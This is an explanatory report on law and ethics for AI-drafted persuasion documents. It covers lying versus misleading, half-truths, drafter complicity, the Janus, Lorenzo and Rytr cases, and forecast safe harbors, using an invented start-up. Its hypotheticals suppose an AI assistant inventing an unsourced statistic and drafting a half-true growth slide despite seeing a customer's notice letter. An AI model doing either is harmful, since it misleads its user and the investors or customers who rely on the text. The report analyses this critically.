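# Optimistic forecasts, puffery and one-sided advocacy in documents written with AI

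## What a persuasion document is and how one can deceive

A persuasion document is a text meant to move a reader towards a decision. Examples include investor pitch decks, advertisements, grant applications and legal briefs. Readers don't expect these documents to be neutral, but law and professional ethics limit how their writers may persuade. People now ask AI assistants to draft them, and the existing rules about honest selling and argument apply to those drafts too.

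A persuasion document involves three parties. The sender is the person or firm that issues the document and wants something from it. The drafter, who was once a copywriter or a junior lawyer, is here an AI assistant working on the sender's instructions. The reader receives the document and may act on it by wiring money, signing a subscription or ruling on a motion. Usually only the sender talks to the assistant. The reader sees only the finished text but bears the consequences of any false belief it creates.

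This report covers three kinds of request. A founder wants a forecast that looks good, a marketing manager wants praise for a product, and a party to a dispute wants only its own side argued.

### An invented company

An imaginary company that sells scheduling software to dental clinics could make all three requests: an investor deck, a product page and a brief in a contract dispute with a customer that has given notice. That customer accounts for 30% of revenue. The company has $1.2 million in annual recurring revenue (the yearly value of its current subscriptions), which has grown 8% a month, net of cancellations, for six months. In a pilot, 9 of 12 clinics saved staff time.

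The notice means that most of the recent revenue growth will disappear. At 8% a month, revenue has risen 59% in six months, from about $756,000 to $1.2 million. Without the departing customer, it would be $840,000, a six-month rise of 11%, or less than 2% a month. The 8% figure is true today because the customer is still paying, but lawyers would call the notice a material fact, meaning one that a reasonable reader would think important to the decision.

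### Lies, misleading truths, half-truths and bullshit

*The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the traditional definition of a lie as a statement that the speaker believes to be false and makes to another person, intending that person to believe it. If the company's founder knows of the notice and writes "No customer has given notice" in the deck, that is a lie. A founder who had not yet opened the letter could write the same sentence and be merely wrong, because the definition depends on what the speaker believes. It also requires a statement, so a company does not lie just by leaving a fact out. The audience can be large, as when an advertisement lies to everyone who reads it. Some philosophers use a broader definition, on which a writer lies by flatly asserting something they do not believe to be true, even if they do not believe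 it to be false either. On that view, a good deal of confident copy about things nobody checked would count as lying.

Misleading, in the narrow sense used here, means saying something true in order to produce a false belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy borrows an example from two linguists. John asks Mary, whom he is dating, whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. Mary answers that Valentino has been sick with mononucleosis for the past two weeks. That is true, but she also went on a date with him the night before. John assumes that she is answering his question, so he wrongly infers that she hasn't seen Valentino. Philosophers of language, following Paul Grice, call this an implicature, something a speaker conveys without asserting it. The company could mislead readers in the same way if its deck had a page of common questions where the answer to "Are you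 losing any customers?" was "Revenue has grown 8% a month, net of cancellations."

*Paltering* (Schauer and Zeckhauser, 2009) takes its title from an old word for the practice and gives an example from Zeckhauser's bridge career. "When I played in the World Pairs Championship recently, we got to the finals" sounds impressive to anyone who does not know that one pair in ten reached the finals.

A half-truth is a true statement that misleads because it omits a material fact. The standard American account comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024). Macquarie owned a business that stored heavy fuel oil. An international rule was about to cap the sulphur in shipping fuel far below the level typical of that oil, and the company did not discuss the rule in its public offering documents. When it later announced a drop in storage contracts,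 its share price fell 41%, and an investor sued over the omission.

The justices held unanimously that silence alone, a "pure omission", does not breach the anti-fraud rule, Rule 10b-5(b). An omission breaches it only if the missing fact makes something the company did say misleading. The Court used an earlier case's description of half-truths, which "state the truth only so far as it goes" and leave out critical qualifying information. Justice Sotomayor's illustration, which SCOTUSblog quoted, contrasted a child who does not tell his parents he ate a whole cake with one who tells them he had dessert. If the scheduling company's deck shows a growth chart but doesn't mention the notice, the company is like the second child. An investor would misread the chart just as badly if the founder had forgotten the letter, though fraud would then be much harder to prove.

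The moral line may fall elsewhere. The ethicist Thomas Carson, whose book is reviewed in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Lying and Deception*, counts mere silence as deception when there is a clear expectation, promise or professional duty to speak. On Carson's account, a tax adviser who knows of an exemption and does not mention it deceives her client. The reviewer was unsure, because the client's expectation does not prove that the adviser meant to cause a false belief. Either way, whether an omission deceives depends largely on what readers are entitled to expect from the document, and that differs between a deck, a web page and a brief.

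Bullshit is a technical term in this literature. In *On Bullshit*, Frankfurt (2005) defined it by its "indifference to how things really are". A liar has to keep track of the truth in order to steer people away from it. A bullshitter chooses or invents statements to suit a purpose, and hides only the fact that their truth was never a concern. If the product page opens with "Front desks lose eleven hours a week to scheduling", a number that nobody looked up but that sounded about right, the claim is bullshit even if the number is correct. Frankfurt thought advertising and public relations were full of classic examples, and noted that the people who make them work tirelessly to get every word right, so a writer can take great care over the effect of a text without caring whether it is accurate.

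In *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) compared that combination to a machine drafter. Developers train language models partly on human ratings, and raters tend to prefer confident, complete answers. Training therefore rewards a model for seeming reliable, whether or not it has grounds for what it asserts. The argument is attractive because it does not require the model to have intentions. But DeVilling overstates the case by claiming that none of the training signals encode truth, and the same paper acknowledges that Anthropic includes truthfulness among its training principles. How often models produce misleading copy has to be measured.

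### Whether misleading is any better than lying

In *Just go ahead and lie*, the philosopher Jennifer Saul argued that, outside a few special contexts, someone who feels a need to deceive might as well lie as mislead. Many people would rather mislead and feel better about themselves for it, but Saul thinks they should not. As Webber (2023) summarises her case, lying and misleading need not differ in intention or outcome, and may hardly differ in means.

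An old reply, which draws on Kant, is that misled people draw the false conclusion themselves and so are partly responsible for it. Saul answers by comparing two mugging victims, according to *Lying, Misleading, and What is Said* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. One keeps to safe streets, while the other wanders through a dangerous district with a bulging wallet on show. The second did more to bring the mugging about, but the mugger is no less guilty. The reviewer found the analogy unsettling because a misled hearer has to form a belief, whereas a mugging victim doesn't have to do anything.

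The reviewer's doubt seems to me to have an answer, and it comes from one of Saul's critics.

Webber (2013), in *Liar!*, pointed out that hearers do not choose to draw these inferences. People in a conversation have to assume that the other party is cooperating, and the false belief follows from that assumption.

Webber still ranks lying as worse than misleading because it does more damage to a speaker's credibility. People who catch a speaker misleading them stop trusting what he implies, but can still trust what he asserts. If they catch him lying, they stop trusting both. Webber's example is a British television interview in which Jeremy Paxman asked the former Home Secretary Michael Howard the same yes-or-no question twelve times, and Howard would not answer yes or no. Viewers could see that he was evading the question, but also that he would go a long way to avoid an outright lie. Bullshit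 falls between misleading and lying on this scale, because its speaker cannot be relied on to believe what he asserts but has not been caught asserting what he knows to be false.

Much of this depends on the reader being able to ask questions. An investor in a meeting can ask "Has anyone given notice?", and the founder must then lie, admit it or evade the question as Howard did, but a clinic manager reading a product page has nobody to ask. The less a document is like a live conversation, the weaker Webber's point is as an excuse for a misleading sentence in it.

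Other philosophers have compared lying and misleading on different grounds. Rees (2014), in *Better lie!*, argued that misleading is worse because it exploits more of the hearer's trust, since the hearer must accept the words and also work out, in good faith, what they imply. Berstler, in *What's the Good of Language?*, defended the usual view that lying is worse with an argument from fairness. Words keep their meanings because speakers generally follow a convention of truthfulness. A liar benefits from that convention without doing a fair share to maintain it, while a misleader, whose words are true, follows it. Berstler concluded that there is always one extra reason not to lie. Viebahn, in *Lying, Misleading and Fairness*, replied that some lies are not unfair in this way and that fairness is not the only relevant difference. *To lie or to mislead?* (2020) takes a middle position. It locates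 the difference in the liar's commitment to a falsehood, which sometimes makes the lie worse, sometimes makes it better and sometimes does not matter.

Ordinary judgement gives the traditional ranking less support than philosophers have assumed. *Is lying morally different from misleading?* reports experiments in which 761 participants read ten matched pairs of cases. Participants generally judged the lie and the misleading statement to be morally equivalent and to have roughly the same consequences for future trust. The finding about trust poses a difficulty for Webber, whose argument predicts a gap, although Webber's claim is about how people have reason to respond as well as how they do respond.

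For anyone assessing a deck or a web page, whether lying is worse than misleading matters less than the size of the literature suggests. Berstler holds that the two are morally identical apart from the unfairness of lying, and that misleading is usually wrong too. An investor who buys in on a false picture of revenue loses the same money whether the picture came from a lie or a misleading truth. Schauer and Zeckhauser add that misleading truths are harder to detect and punish than lies, so people use them more, and the total harm may well be greater. They offer this as a conjecture, without a count. If every sentence in a document is true, the sender may be less at fault, but the document may still be dishonest.

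### Why taking a side is not in itself deception

One-sidedness is not in itself a fault. A reader who knows whose document it is expects the sender to make the best case and discounts it accordingly. If the reader ends up with a roughly accurate belief, the sender has not deceived them. Schauer and Zeckhauser observe that people make this adjustment when they read inflated letters of recommendation. They doubt that a car dealer's "cream puff" or an estate agent's "prestigious" counts as even mild paltering, because almost every buyer knows that sellers talk this way. Advertising law similarly tolerates vague praise, known as puffery.

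Economists have a stronger version of the argument that also covers silence. Suppose software companies can prove their customer-retention rates, and investors know they can. The company with the best rate will publish it. Investors then infer that every silent company has a lower rate, so the second-best company gains by publishing too, and so on until only the worst has a reason to stay silent. If everyone reasons this way, investors take a missing retention figure as a sign of a poor rate, so omitting it doesn't deceive them.

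*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) describes a simple laboratory game in which one player held private information and could reveal it to another or say nothing. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of the silence, at least without repeated feedback on how accurate their guesses were. Senders predicted the receivers' behaviour accurately on average, and those who withheld more tended to be those who expected to gain by it. A funding round differs greatly from a laboratory game, and a professional investor who has read a thousand decks may have had the feedback that the players lacked. Still, the result is evidence against assuming that readers will generally see through an omission.

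The defence that readers discount one-sided claims therefore holds only if they know the source. Advertisers sometimes print a government warning about mail tampering on an envelope and leave off the return address, so that a sales letter looks official. A reader who takes it for official post won't discount its claims. The scheduling company would mislead readers in the same way if it published its product page as an independent comparison of dental software.

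The reader must also be able to check the claims, or at least the ones the decision depends on. A clinic can try a demonstration to see whether the calendar is easy to use, but it has no practical way to test the figure of eleven hours a week.

The sender must also not withhold decisive facts that only the sender has. General suspicion is a poor substitute for those facts. An investor who discounts every founder's growth rate by a quarter will read 8% a month as 6%. Without the departing customer, the six-month average is below 2%, and the investor can't reach that figure by a rule of thumb and needs to know about the letter.

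The company's three documents meet these conditions to different degrees. The brief meets them best, because the judge knows which side filed it, and the departing customer has its own copy of the contract and good reason to point out clauses that the company's lawyer left out. That check is weaker for facts in the company's private records, which the customer may never see. The deck's reader knows who wrote it and can ask questions, but may not know which ones to ask. The product page's reader is the least protected. A clinic manager knows that the company wrote the page, but she cannot see the pilot data, and she may choose scheduling software only once in several years. If the page has only the claim "Clinics save staff time", she has to guess how many did. "Nine of twelve pilot clinics saved staff time" would still help sell the software, and she could decide for herself how much weight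 to give it.

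## Whose statement is it when an assistant writes the draft?

An assistant working on a pitch deck writes messages to the founder and slides for the founder to send to investors. If it tells the founder "The growth chart matches your spreadsheet" and the chart does not match, it has made a false statement to the user, and all the ordinary rules about honesty apply. It is harder to say whose statement a slide is. The "we" in "We have grown 8% a month" does not include the assistant, but the sentence could still mislead an investor.

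### Animator, author and principal

In *Forms of Talk*, the sociologist Erving Goffman (1981) argued that the everyday word "speaker" covers several roles. The animator utters the words. The author chooses the sentiments and the wording. The principal is the person whose position the words establish, "someone who is committed to what the words say". Usually one person fills all three roles. But when an interpreter translates a politician's speech, the interpreter is the animator, the politician is the principal, and a speechwriter may be the author.

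For the deck, the company is the principal and the assistant does most or all of the author's work. Goffman's author chooses both the sentiments and the words, but a user and an assistant can divide those choices. A founder who supplies the growth figure and asks for a crisp sentence has already chosen the claim, so the assistant only phrases it. A marketing manager who asks for "a punchy opening about wasted time" and gets back "Front desks lose eleven hours a week to scheduling" has chosen little beyond the topic and tone, and she first sees the supposed fact when she reads the draft.

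Authors sometimes have to answer for words that another person voices. *Interactive Footing* (2007) applies Goffman's roles to a conversation in which Ann repeats something her husband, Don, said. Ann is the animator, the person voicing the words, but in telling the story she holds Don to account for the remark. The example settles little about hired writers, though, because Don had been speaking for himself.

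### The argument that honesty stops at the draft

Goffman's distinction suggests an argument that would excuse a drafter from honesty norms altogether:

1. Honesty norms bind people only in what they themselves assert.
2. A commissioned draft is not an assertion by its drafter.
3. So a drafter who writes a false draft breaks no honesty norm.

The claim that a commissioned draft is not its drafter's own assertion is mostly right. On the traditional definition, lying requires making a statement, and a ghostwriter makes none to the audience. If drafts were their drafters' assertions, an assistant that wrote both sides of a school debate would be lying in one of them. Ghostwriting can still deceive people about who wrote something. An admissions officer reads a personal essay partly as evidence of how well the applicant writes, so a bought essay misleads her even if every sentence in it is true.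 Investors rarely read a pitch deck as evidence of writing ability, because they want to know whether the company stands behind the numbers.

But the user reads the draft before anyone else does. When the assistant hands over a product page with "eleven hours a week" in it, the manager will assume that the number has a source, as she would if a copywriter had written the page, because nothing in her request invited fiction. If the assistant invented the number, it has misled her before any clinic sees the page. Honesty towards the user therefore rules out unmarked inventions in a draft, even if the assistant asserts nothing to anyone else. The assistant could instead leave a gap marked "figure and source needed" or add a note telling her that the number is a placeholder.

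The claim about the scope of honesty is weaker. Half-truths and misleading truths also deceive, so honesty norms must cover more than the literal content of assertions. A defender of the argument can widen the premise to cover everything a person communicates on their own behalf. That version is more plausible, but it still doesn't quite fit how people ordinarily use the word "dishonest". Most people would call an accountant dishonest for preparing false accounts for a client to sign, without asking whose assertion the accounts were.

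Even if the defender is right that "honesty" is the wrong word for what the accountant lacks, that conclusion doesn't excuse much. A drafter could comply with every norm about its own statements and still do wrong by knowingly helping someone else to deceive, just as a getaway driver does wrong without personally robbing the bank.

### Complicity, and the reply that only the sender knows

Complicity is responsibility for contributing to a wrong that another person commits. It applies to deeds as well as words, and Goffman's roles may too. Sidnell's *Reframing Footing* discusses the anthropologist Paul Kockelman's suggestion that these roles extend to every kind of human action. If so, one party can be the author of a deception that another carries out as its own.

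In American law, complicity depends on the help given and the helper's state of mind, and the required state of mind varies by area of law. Andrew Ferguson, then a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, described several of these standards in a dissent published in the Federal Register (2024). Federal criminal law requires a specific intent to facilitate the crime. Under the standard statement of tort law, a helper is liable if he knows that the other person's conduct is a breach of duty and gives substantial assistance or encouragement. The securities statutes also cover helpers who are merely reckless, although only the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can enforce that provision.

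Help with drafting can easily be substantial, because a misleading slide misleads through its wording and choice of chart, and the drafter supplies both. A founder could probably get the same slide from another tool, so one refusal makes less difference, but that doesn't change what the drafter contributed to the slide the investor saw.

People who defend the drafter usually focus on the other half of the test. They argue that only the sender knows the facts, so only the sender is responsible.

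An assistant often can't tell whether a founder's claims are true, because it sees only what the founder has typed or uploaded. It can't call the customers or inspect the bank account. If it treated every growth figure as suspect, it would be useless to honest founders, who are presumably the majority. The founder can read the draft, correct it or throw it away.

The founder is fully responsible for what she sends, but that does not make the drafter any less responsible. If two thieves carry a piano down the stairs, neither is excused because the other helped. A drafter who doesn't know that a statement is misleading has a defence, but loses it on finding out. Some drafters also have duties that come with their position. A lawyer owes the court candor, and OpenAI has a rule for its models about misleading third parties.

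### Speechwriters and senders in securities law

The drafter's defence had its greatest success in *Janus Capital Group v. First Derivative Traders* (2011). Janus Capital Management was the investment adviser to the Janus mutual funds and took a large part in preparing their prospectuses. Investors could read those prospectuses as a promise that the adviser would curb market timing, a legal strategy in which traders exploit the delay in a fund's once-a-day pricing at the expense of its other investors. In September 2003 New York's attorney general alleged that the adviser's parent company had secretly arranged to permit market timing. The parent's share price fell by nearly 25% that month, and its shareholders sued both companies under Rule 10b-5(b), which forbids anyone to "make" an untrue statement of a material fact.

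The U.S. Supreme Court ruled 5–4 against the shareholders. Justice Thomas wrote that the maker of a statement under Rule 10b-5(b) is whoever has "ultimate authority" over its content and over whether and how to communicate it, which is the role Goffman calls the principal. Thomas compared the adviser to a speechwriter, who may draft every word of a speech while the person delivering it controls the content and takes the credit or blame. The majority rejected the shareholders' comparison with a playwright whose lines an actor delivers, and the government's argument that "make" means "create". The fund was a separate legal entity with its own board, it had filed the prospectuses, and nothing in them attributed a statement to the adviser.

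The ruling concerns only whom private investors can sue under one clause, and it does not clear drafters of wrongdoing in general. The majority read that clause narrowly partly because Congress had never expressly created the private suit. The Janus companies had already settled the market-timing allegations in 2004, agreeing to cut their fees by $125 million and to pay another $100 million in penalties and repayments.

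Justice Breyer, dissenting, thought that in ordinary English several people can make a statement if each has a hand in producing it. He also described a case that fits the speechwriter comparison poorly, in which the adviser's managers write a false prospectus and fool both the fund's board and the public. The managers know the truth but are not the makers of the false statements, because the board has ultimate authority over the prospectus. Since the board is innocent, there would be no primary violator, and Breyer doubted that even the SEC could charge the managers with aiding a violation.

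Breyer's case reverses the assumption that the sender knows best, and something similar happens when an assistant invents a statistic. The manager publishes "eleven hours a week" in good faith because she thinks the assistant found the figure somewhere, and clinics believe it because a real company has put its name to it. In both cases the party with authority over the statement has been fooled, although Breyer's managers, unlike the assistant, meant to deceive.

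Eight years later, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Lorenzo v. SEC* (2019) dealt with a man who had sent false statements written by someone else. Francis Lorenzo was director of investment banking at a Staten Island brokerage firm. The firm was selling $15 million of debt for Waste2Energy, a company that claimed to turn solid waste into clean energy. In June 2009 Waste2Energy valued its assets at about $14 million, most of it intellectual property. In early October it disclosed that the intellectual property was worthless and that its total assets had been $370,552. Lorenzo was told of this, but on 14 October he emailed two prospective investors that the offering had "3 layers of protection", including $10 million in "confirmed assets".

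Lorenzo's boss had supplied and approved the text. Lorenzo pasted it into the emails, signed them as vice president and invited the investors to call with questions. The SEC fined him $15,000 and barred him from the securities industry for life.

The justices assumed that the boss was the maker of the statements. They held, six to two, that Lorenzo had still broken the parts of Rule 10b-5 that forbid fraudulent schemes and practices, because he sent statements he knew to be false with intent to defraud. Breyer, now writing for the majority, added that *Janus* would still protect someone who neither makes nor disseminates false information and is not involved in some other form of fraud.

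Thomas dissented because he considered Lorenzo's role essentially administrative. According to JD Supra, Thomas saw no principle in the ruling that would protect a secretary whose employer tells her to send a false message from her own account. The majority accepted that holding a mailroom clerk liable would typically be inappropriate, but pointed out that Lorenzo had written directly to investors as a vice president and had offered to answer their questions.

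An assistant that only writes a slide is in roughly the speechwriter's position. An assistant that uses the founder's email to send the deck to forty investors and answer their questions is doing much of what Lorenzo did. But these rules apply to people and firms, and Lorenzo's liability depended on an intent to deceive, which would be hard to establish for software. For now, legal responsibility rests with the business behind the software. In an October 2026 opinion article, *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, Zweifel-Keegan argued that liability under consumer-protection law extends to what autonomous agents do.

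### The case against Rytr

The FTC has tried once to hold the supplier of an AI writing tool responsible for what its users might do with the drafts. Rytr sold a writing assistant with 43 "use cases", including emails, product descriptions and story plots. Subscribers could generate unlimited text for $29 a month. In April 2021 Rytr added a "Testimonial & Review" use case, in which the user chose a tone, typed a few keywords and received up to three finished reviews.

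The FTC's *Complaint*, published in September 2024, gives examples of reviews generated by Rytr's software. One user entered only "this product" and "dog shampoo", and the software returned a review by a delighted dog owner whose pet smelled better, shed less and had a shinier coat. Another asked about a roofing company and got a testimonial that began "I am a roofer by trade". According to Rytr's records, 24 subscribers had each generated more than 10,000 reviews. One customer produced over 39,200 reviews of "replica" designer handbags and watches in December 2022, which is more than 1,200 a day.

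The FTC mainly argued that Rytr had supplied the "means and instrumentalities" of deception. This theory goes back to *FTC v. Winsted Hosiery Co.* (1922), about a company that falsely labelled its clothing as wool. The company argued that it had deceived nobody, because the shops that bought from it knew the labels were false. The Supreme Court held it responsible for giving the shops the means to defraud their customers. Under this theory, a drafter can't defend itself by saying that its client knew the truth. The FTC also charged Rytr with an unfair practice, alleging that the service had little or no legitimate use and would flood the market with fake reviews.

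Rytr settled, so no court ruled on either charge. The final order, issued in December 2024, banned it from offering any service for generating reviews or testimonials. The consumer group Truth in Advertising (2024) had filed a comment stressing that users did not have to enter anything about their own experience of a product to get a detailed account of it.

Commissioners Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak dissented. Both objected that the FTC had not identified any posted review written with Rytr. Holyoak thought the majority had wrongly treated a drafting aid as a publisher, since users chose the tone, revised the text and decided whether to post it. She argued that even a wrong draft could be useful to them. A dog owner who read in a draft that the shampoo had reduced shedding might remember that her dog was shedding more, and say so in her review.

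Ferguson argued that if a possible unlawful use were enough, the makers of pencils, paper and word processors would be liable too. He compared Rytr's tool to the Betamax video recorder, which the Supreme Court had refused to ban in 1984 because it had substantial lawful uses. He wrote that the supplier of a product with both lawful and unlawful uses is liable only if it knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use the product to deceive. The leading example is *Waltham Watch Co. v. FTC* (1963), in which a clockmaker licensed its famous trademark to a firm that used it to pass off other clocks as the clockmaker's own. Licensing a trademark is ordinary business, but the court held the clockmaker liable because it knew about the fraud and did nothing to stop it.

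The FTC has since adopted Ferguson's view. On 22 December 2025, it set aside the Rytr order, citing the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025). In its *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the Commission, chaired by Ferguson, concluded that the original complaint had failed to describe any violation. But it kept the underlying doctrine and said a supplier may be liable if it gave sellers deceptive marketing material, if its product is inherently deceptive, or if it knows or has reason to know that the customer will use the product to break the law.

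The FTC was right that a review generator can have honest users, and that nobody had shown that any of the reviews reached a consumer. Its treatment of authorship is less convincing. It rejected the idea that Rytr had supplied deceptive marketing material because, at most, Rytr's customers might have created some with the tool. But when a user typed "dog shampoo", Rytr's software, unlike a pencil, supplied both the claim of a shinier coat and the wording. Holyoak's point that users can correct a draft is fair, but it helps most when they have experience of the product to check the draft against. Someone generating 1,200 handbag reviews a day does not. Those volumes might have supported a charge that Rytr had reason to know of deceptive use, but the FTC had not alleged that Rytr knew of any, or even that anyone had published the reviews.

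### With the letter and without it

Suppose the founder of the dental-scheduling company uploads a revenue spreadsheet and asks for a slide about growth. The assistant puts "Revenue has grown 8% a month for six months, net of cancellations" above a rising chart. The spreadsheet may be all the assistant has, or the founder may have uploaded a folder that also contains the departing customer's letter of notice.

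The slide, and the loss to an investor who relies on it, are the same whether or not the assistant has seen the letter. If it hasn't, it has phrased a true figure for the founder, who is best placed to vouch for it, and the half-truth is the founder's alone. The assistant was at worst careless in not asking whether any large customer was leaving, as a careful drafter might have done, particularly if the spreadsheet showed how much depended on one account.

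With the letter, the assistant can work out how little growth is left without that customer. It still asserts nothing to the investor, and under *Janus* a human drafter in its place would not be the maker of the statement. But the sender is no longer the only one who knows the facts. A drafter that writes the slide without mentioning the letter is helping to mislead the investor, much as Lorenzo did after hearing that the assets were worthless.

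People disagree about whether a language model knows anything in the sense that courts have in mind. It is simpler to ask whether the letter was in the material the assistant was working from, and whether a competent human drafter with the same folder would have seen that it mattered. This avoids most of the dispute. The test is close to the law's "reason to know", and it allows for degrees. A letter the founder pasted into the conversation a minute ago counts for more than one on page 90 of an appendix she asked the assistant to reformat last week.

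The Rytr papers leave open whether a court would treat the contents of one user's folder as something the developer knew. The commissioners were arguing about Rytr's usage records, which a company can inspect, not about the material available to its software during a particular task.

What the drafter knows about the reader also matters. If the founder mentions that the investor received the letter last week, the slide may be harmless, because the investor can read the chart with the letter in mind. If she instead writes "Leave out the letter, they'll walk away if they see it", her purpose is clear. A human assistant who went ahead after that instruction might even have the intent required for a criminal offence.

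A rule that depends on what the drafter knows gives a dishonest founder a reason to keep the letter out of the folder. That is a drawback, but the blame stays with her, since she has deceived the investor and hidden the letter from the drafter. It would be worse if developers responded by building assistants that avoid looking at what users give them. The "reckless" and "reason to know" standards exist partly to stop people from benefiting from that kind of ignorance.

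Ignorance is no defence for the figure of eleven hours a week. The assistant added the figure without any document to support it, which is different from overlooking a document that would have corrected it. The marketing manager cannot be the one person who knows the facts, because she got this figure from the draft.

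## Optimistic forecasts and the securities safe harbor

Suppose the founder of the dental-scheduling company asks for another slide, projecting revenue. The quickest way to make it is to extend the recent trend. At 8% monthly growth, $1.2 million in annual recurring revenue becomes about $3.0 million in 12 months (1.2 × 1.08¹²) and $19.2 million in 36. The arithmetic is correct, and nobody can prove today that the company won't reach those figures.

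The letter of notice lowers starting revenue to $840,000, and 8% monthly growth from there gives about $2.1 million in 12 months and $13.4 million in 36. Whether 8% is still a sensible rate depends on when the departing customer signed up. If it joined within the last six months, revenue from everyone else has grown less than 2% a month, and another year at that pace gives only about $1.04 million. If it had been paying the same $360,000 a year all along, revenue from the others has more than doubled, and 8% would be a cautious guess. The company's billing records would show when the customer signed up, but an investor who sees only the slide has no reason to ask for them.

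### When a forecast deceives from the start

A forecast can turn out wrong without having been a lie, because nobody can know in January what revenue will be in December. But a person who gives an investor a forecast also makes implied claims about the present, and these are either true or false on the day the forecast goes out. In a 1989 case against Apple Computer, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, identified three: the forecaster genuinely believes the prediction, has a reasonable basis for it, and knows of no undisclosed fact that seriously undermines it.

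A founder who expects $1 million but writes $3 million in her forecast is lying in the ordinary sense, because she reports an expectation she doesn't have.

A founder who has convinced herself that revenue will reach $19.2 million may be sincere, but six months of growth at one small company is thin evidence for a rate that would have to hold for three years and multiply revenue by sixteen. If she asked an assistant for "something ambitious" and never looked at how it reached the number, the forecast comes close to what Frankfurt called bullshit, a statement made without concern for whether it is true.

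Leaving out the letter can make a forecast misleading even when the founder believes the forecast and has reasons for it. Perhaps she is in talks with two chains of clinics and expects to replace the lost revenue by spring. She may be right, but the investor would still want to weigh those talks against the letter herself, and she can't do that when the slide doesn't mention the letter.

The U.S. Supreme Court addressed the same problem for opinions in *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015). Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, wrote in the registration statement for a share offering that it believed its contracts complied with the law. The federal government later accused it of taking kickbacks from drug manufacturers. Investors sued under Section 11 of the Securities Act, which makes a company liable for false or misleading statements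 in a registration statement whether or not it meant to deceive.

Justice Kagan wrote that a sincere statement of opinion is not an untrue statement of fact just because it proves mistaken. But an opinion can create liability if the speaker doesn't hold it, or if the sentence contains a false factual claim, such as a wrong reason for the belief. It can also mislead if the speaker omits facts about its knowledge or inquiry that conflict with what a reasonable investor would take from the statement. Kagan's example was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer, or while knowing that the federal government disagrees.

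Kagan also set a limit that helps honest forecasters. A company does not have to disclose every fact that cuts against its opinion, because reasonable investors understand that people form opinions by weighing facts on both sides. It might not have to mention one junior lawyer's doubts if more senior colleagues disagreed. Likewise, the founder does not have to list every clinic that has complained about the price. The notice is different, because an investor who reads "We expect to reach $3.0 million" will assume that the founder has checked whether her existing customers are staying.

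### What Congress protected in 1995

Companies used to have good reason to withhold forecasts, because any forecast that missed might bring a lawsuit, and a wrong prediction is easy to describe as dishonest in hindsight. Congress responded with the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, which created a safe harbor, a rule that shields a statement from liability if it meets set conditions. The Act added nearly the same text to the two main securities statutes. Section 77z-2 of the U.S. Code, *Application of safe harbor for forward-looking statements*, covers share offerings, and section 78u-5 covers most other company statements.

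The safe harbor protects only forward-looking statements. These include management's plans, projections of financial items such as revenue and earnings, statements of future economic performance, and the assumptions behind any of them. "We will reach $3.0 million in 12 months" is forward-looking, but "Revenue has grown 8% a month" is not, because it reports past results.

Courts have had to decide whether some sentences are predictions or statements of present fact. When the drug maker Ivax announced that "the challenges unique to this period in our history are now behind us", investors argued that a sentence in the present tense could not be a prediction. In *Harris v. Ivax Corporation*, Judge Cox (1999) disagreed because nobody could tell until later whether the sentence was true. By the same reasoning, "We are well positioned for growth" is forward-looking. Reports that prices had fallen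 and that a customer owing $16 million had gone bankrupt were statements of observed fact, so the safe harbor would not have protected them if investors had alleged that they were false.

A forward-looking statement can then qualify by any of three routes. The statute joins them with "or", so a company needs only one.

Under the cautionary-language route, the company must identify the statement as forward-looking and attach "meaningful cautionary statements identifying important factors" that could make results differ materially. The immateriality route covers forecasts that would not matter to a reasonable investor's decision, including much vague corporate optimism, which courts treat as puffery.

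Under the actual-knowledge route, the investor must prove that the person who made the forecast actually knew it was false or misleading. If a company made it, the investor must show that an executive officer made or approved it with that knowledge. This is harder than proving recklessness, which is enough in most fraud suits under Rule 10b-5. An officer who recklessly approves a forecast without checking it does not actually know that it is false. The route therefore gives some protection to an executive who approves a machine-drafted projection without opening the spreadsheet behind it, although readers would want the law to discourage such carelessness.

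The caution requirement is lighter for spoken forecasts. An executive on a call with analysts can say that the forecast is forward-looking, that actual results could differ materially, and that a named and readily available document lists the important factors that could cause the difference. That document must contain an adequate warning. The safe harbor imposes no duty to update a forecast.

Under the safe harbor, a judge can consider the company's warnings on a motion to dismiss, before the investor has obtained any internal documents. If the company later seeks summary judgment based on the safe harbor, the statute halts most document requests while the judge decides. An investor who suspects that executives didn't believe their own forecast may therefore lose without seeing the emails that could prove it.

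### Why a start-up's deck falls outside

The U.S. Code limits this protection to companies that file regular public reports with the SEC, along with their officers and certain others, such as underwriters passing on the company's information. A private start-up doesn't file those reports, so the dental-scheduling company can't use the safe harbor, whatever warning it prints on the slide. This is true even if an assistant copies a public company's "forward-looking statements" paragraph into the deck.

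A company would not gain the protection immediately by going public, because the statute excludes forecasts made in connection with an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public. It also excludes forecasts in financial statements prepared under standard accounting rules, forecasts in tender offers, and forecasts by companies that issue penny stock. A company loses the protection for three years if a court or agency finds that it violated the anti-fraud laws.

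The safe harbor applies only "in any private action", meaning a suit by investors, so the SEC can still bring a case over a forecast that investors cannot sue about. The dismissal of an investor suit doesn't establish that a forecast was honest, or even legal.

Start-ups do have an older, court-made defence, the "bespeaks caution" doctrine. Under it, specific warnings can make an optimistic statement harmless, because a reasonable investor reads the two together. In a 1993 case, buyers of bonds for Donald Trump's Taj Mahal casino sued over a prospectus that predicted enough income to pay the debt. They lost because the prospectus also explained at length why the casino might not earn that much. Judge Easterbrook (2004), in *Asher, Brian v. Baxter Int'l Inc*, noted that courts apply this doctrine to statements the statute excludes, such as those in tender offers. But the defences are not always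 interchangeable, as the law firm Venable warns in *Forward-Looking Statements* (2024). The court-made doctrine has no counterpart to the statute's actual-knowledge route, and courts have been reluctant to let it excuse hiding a known fact.

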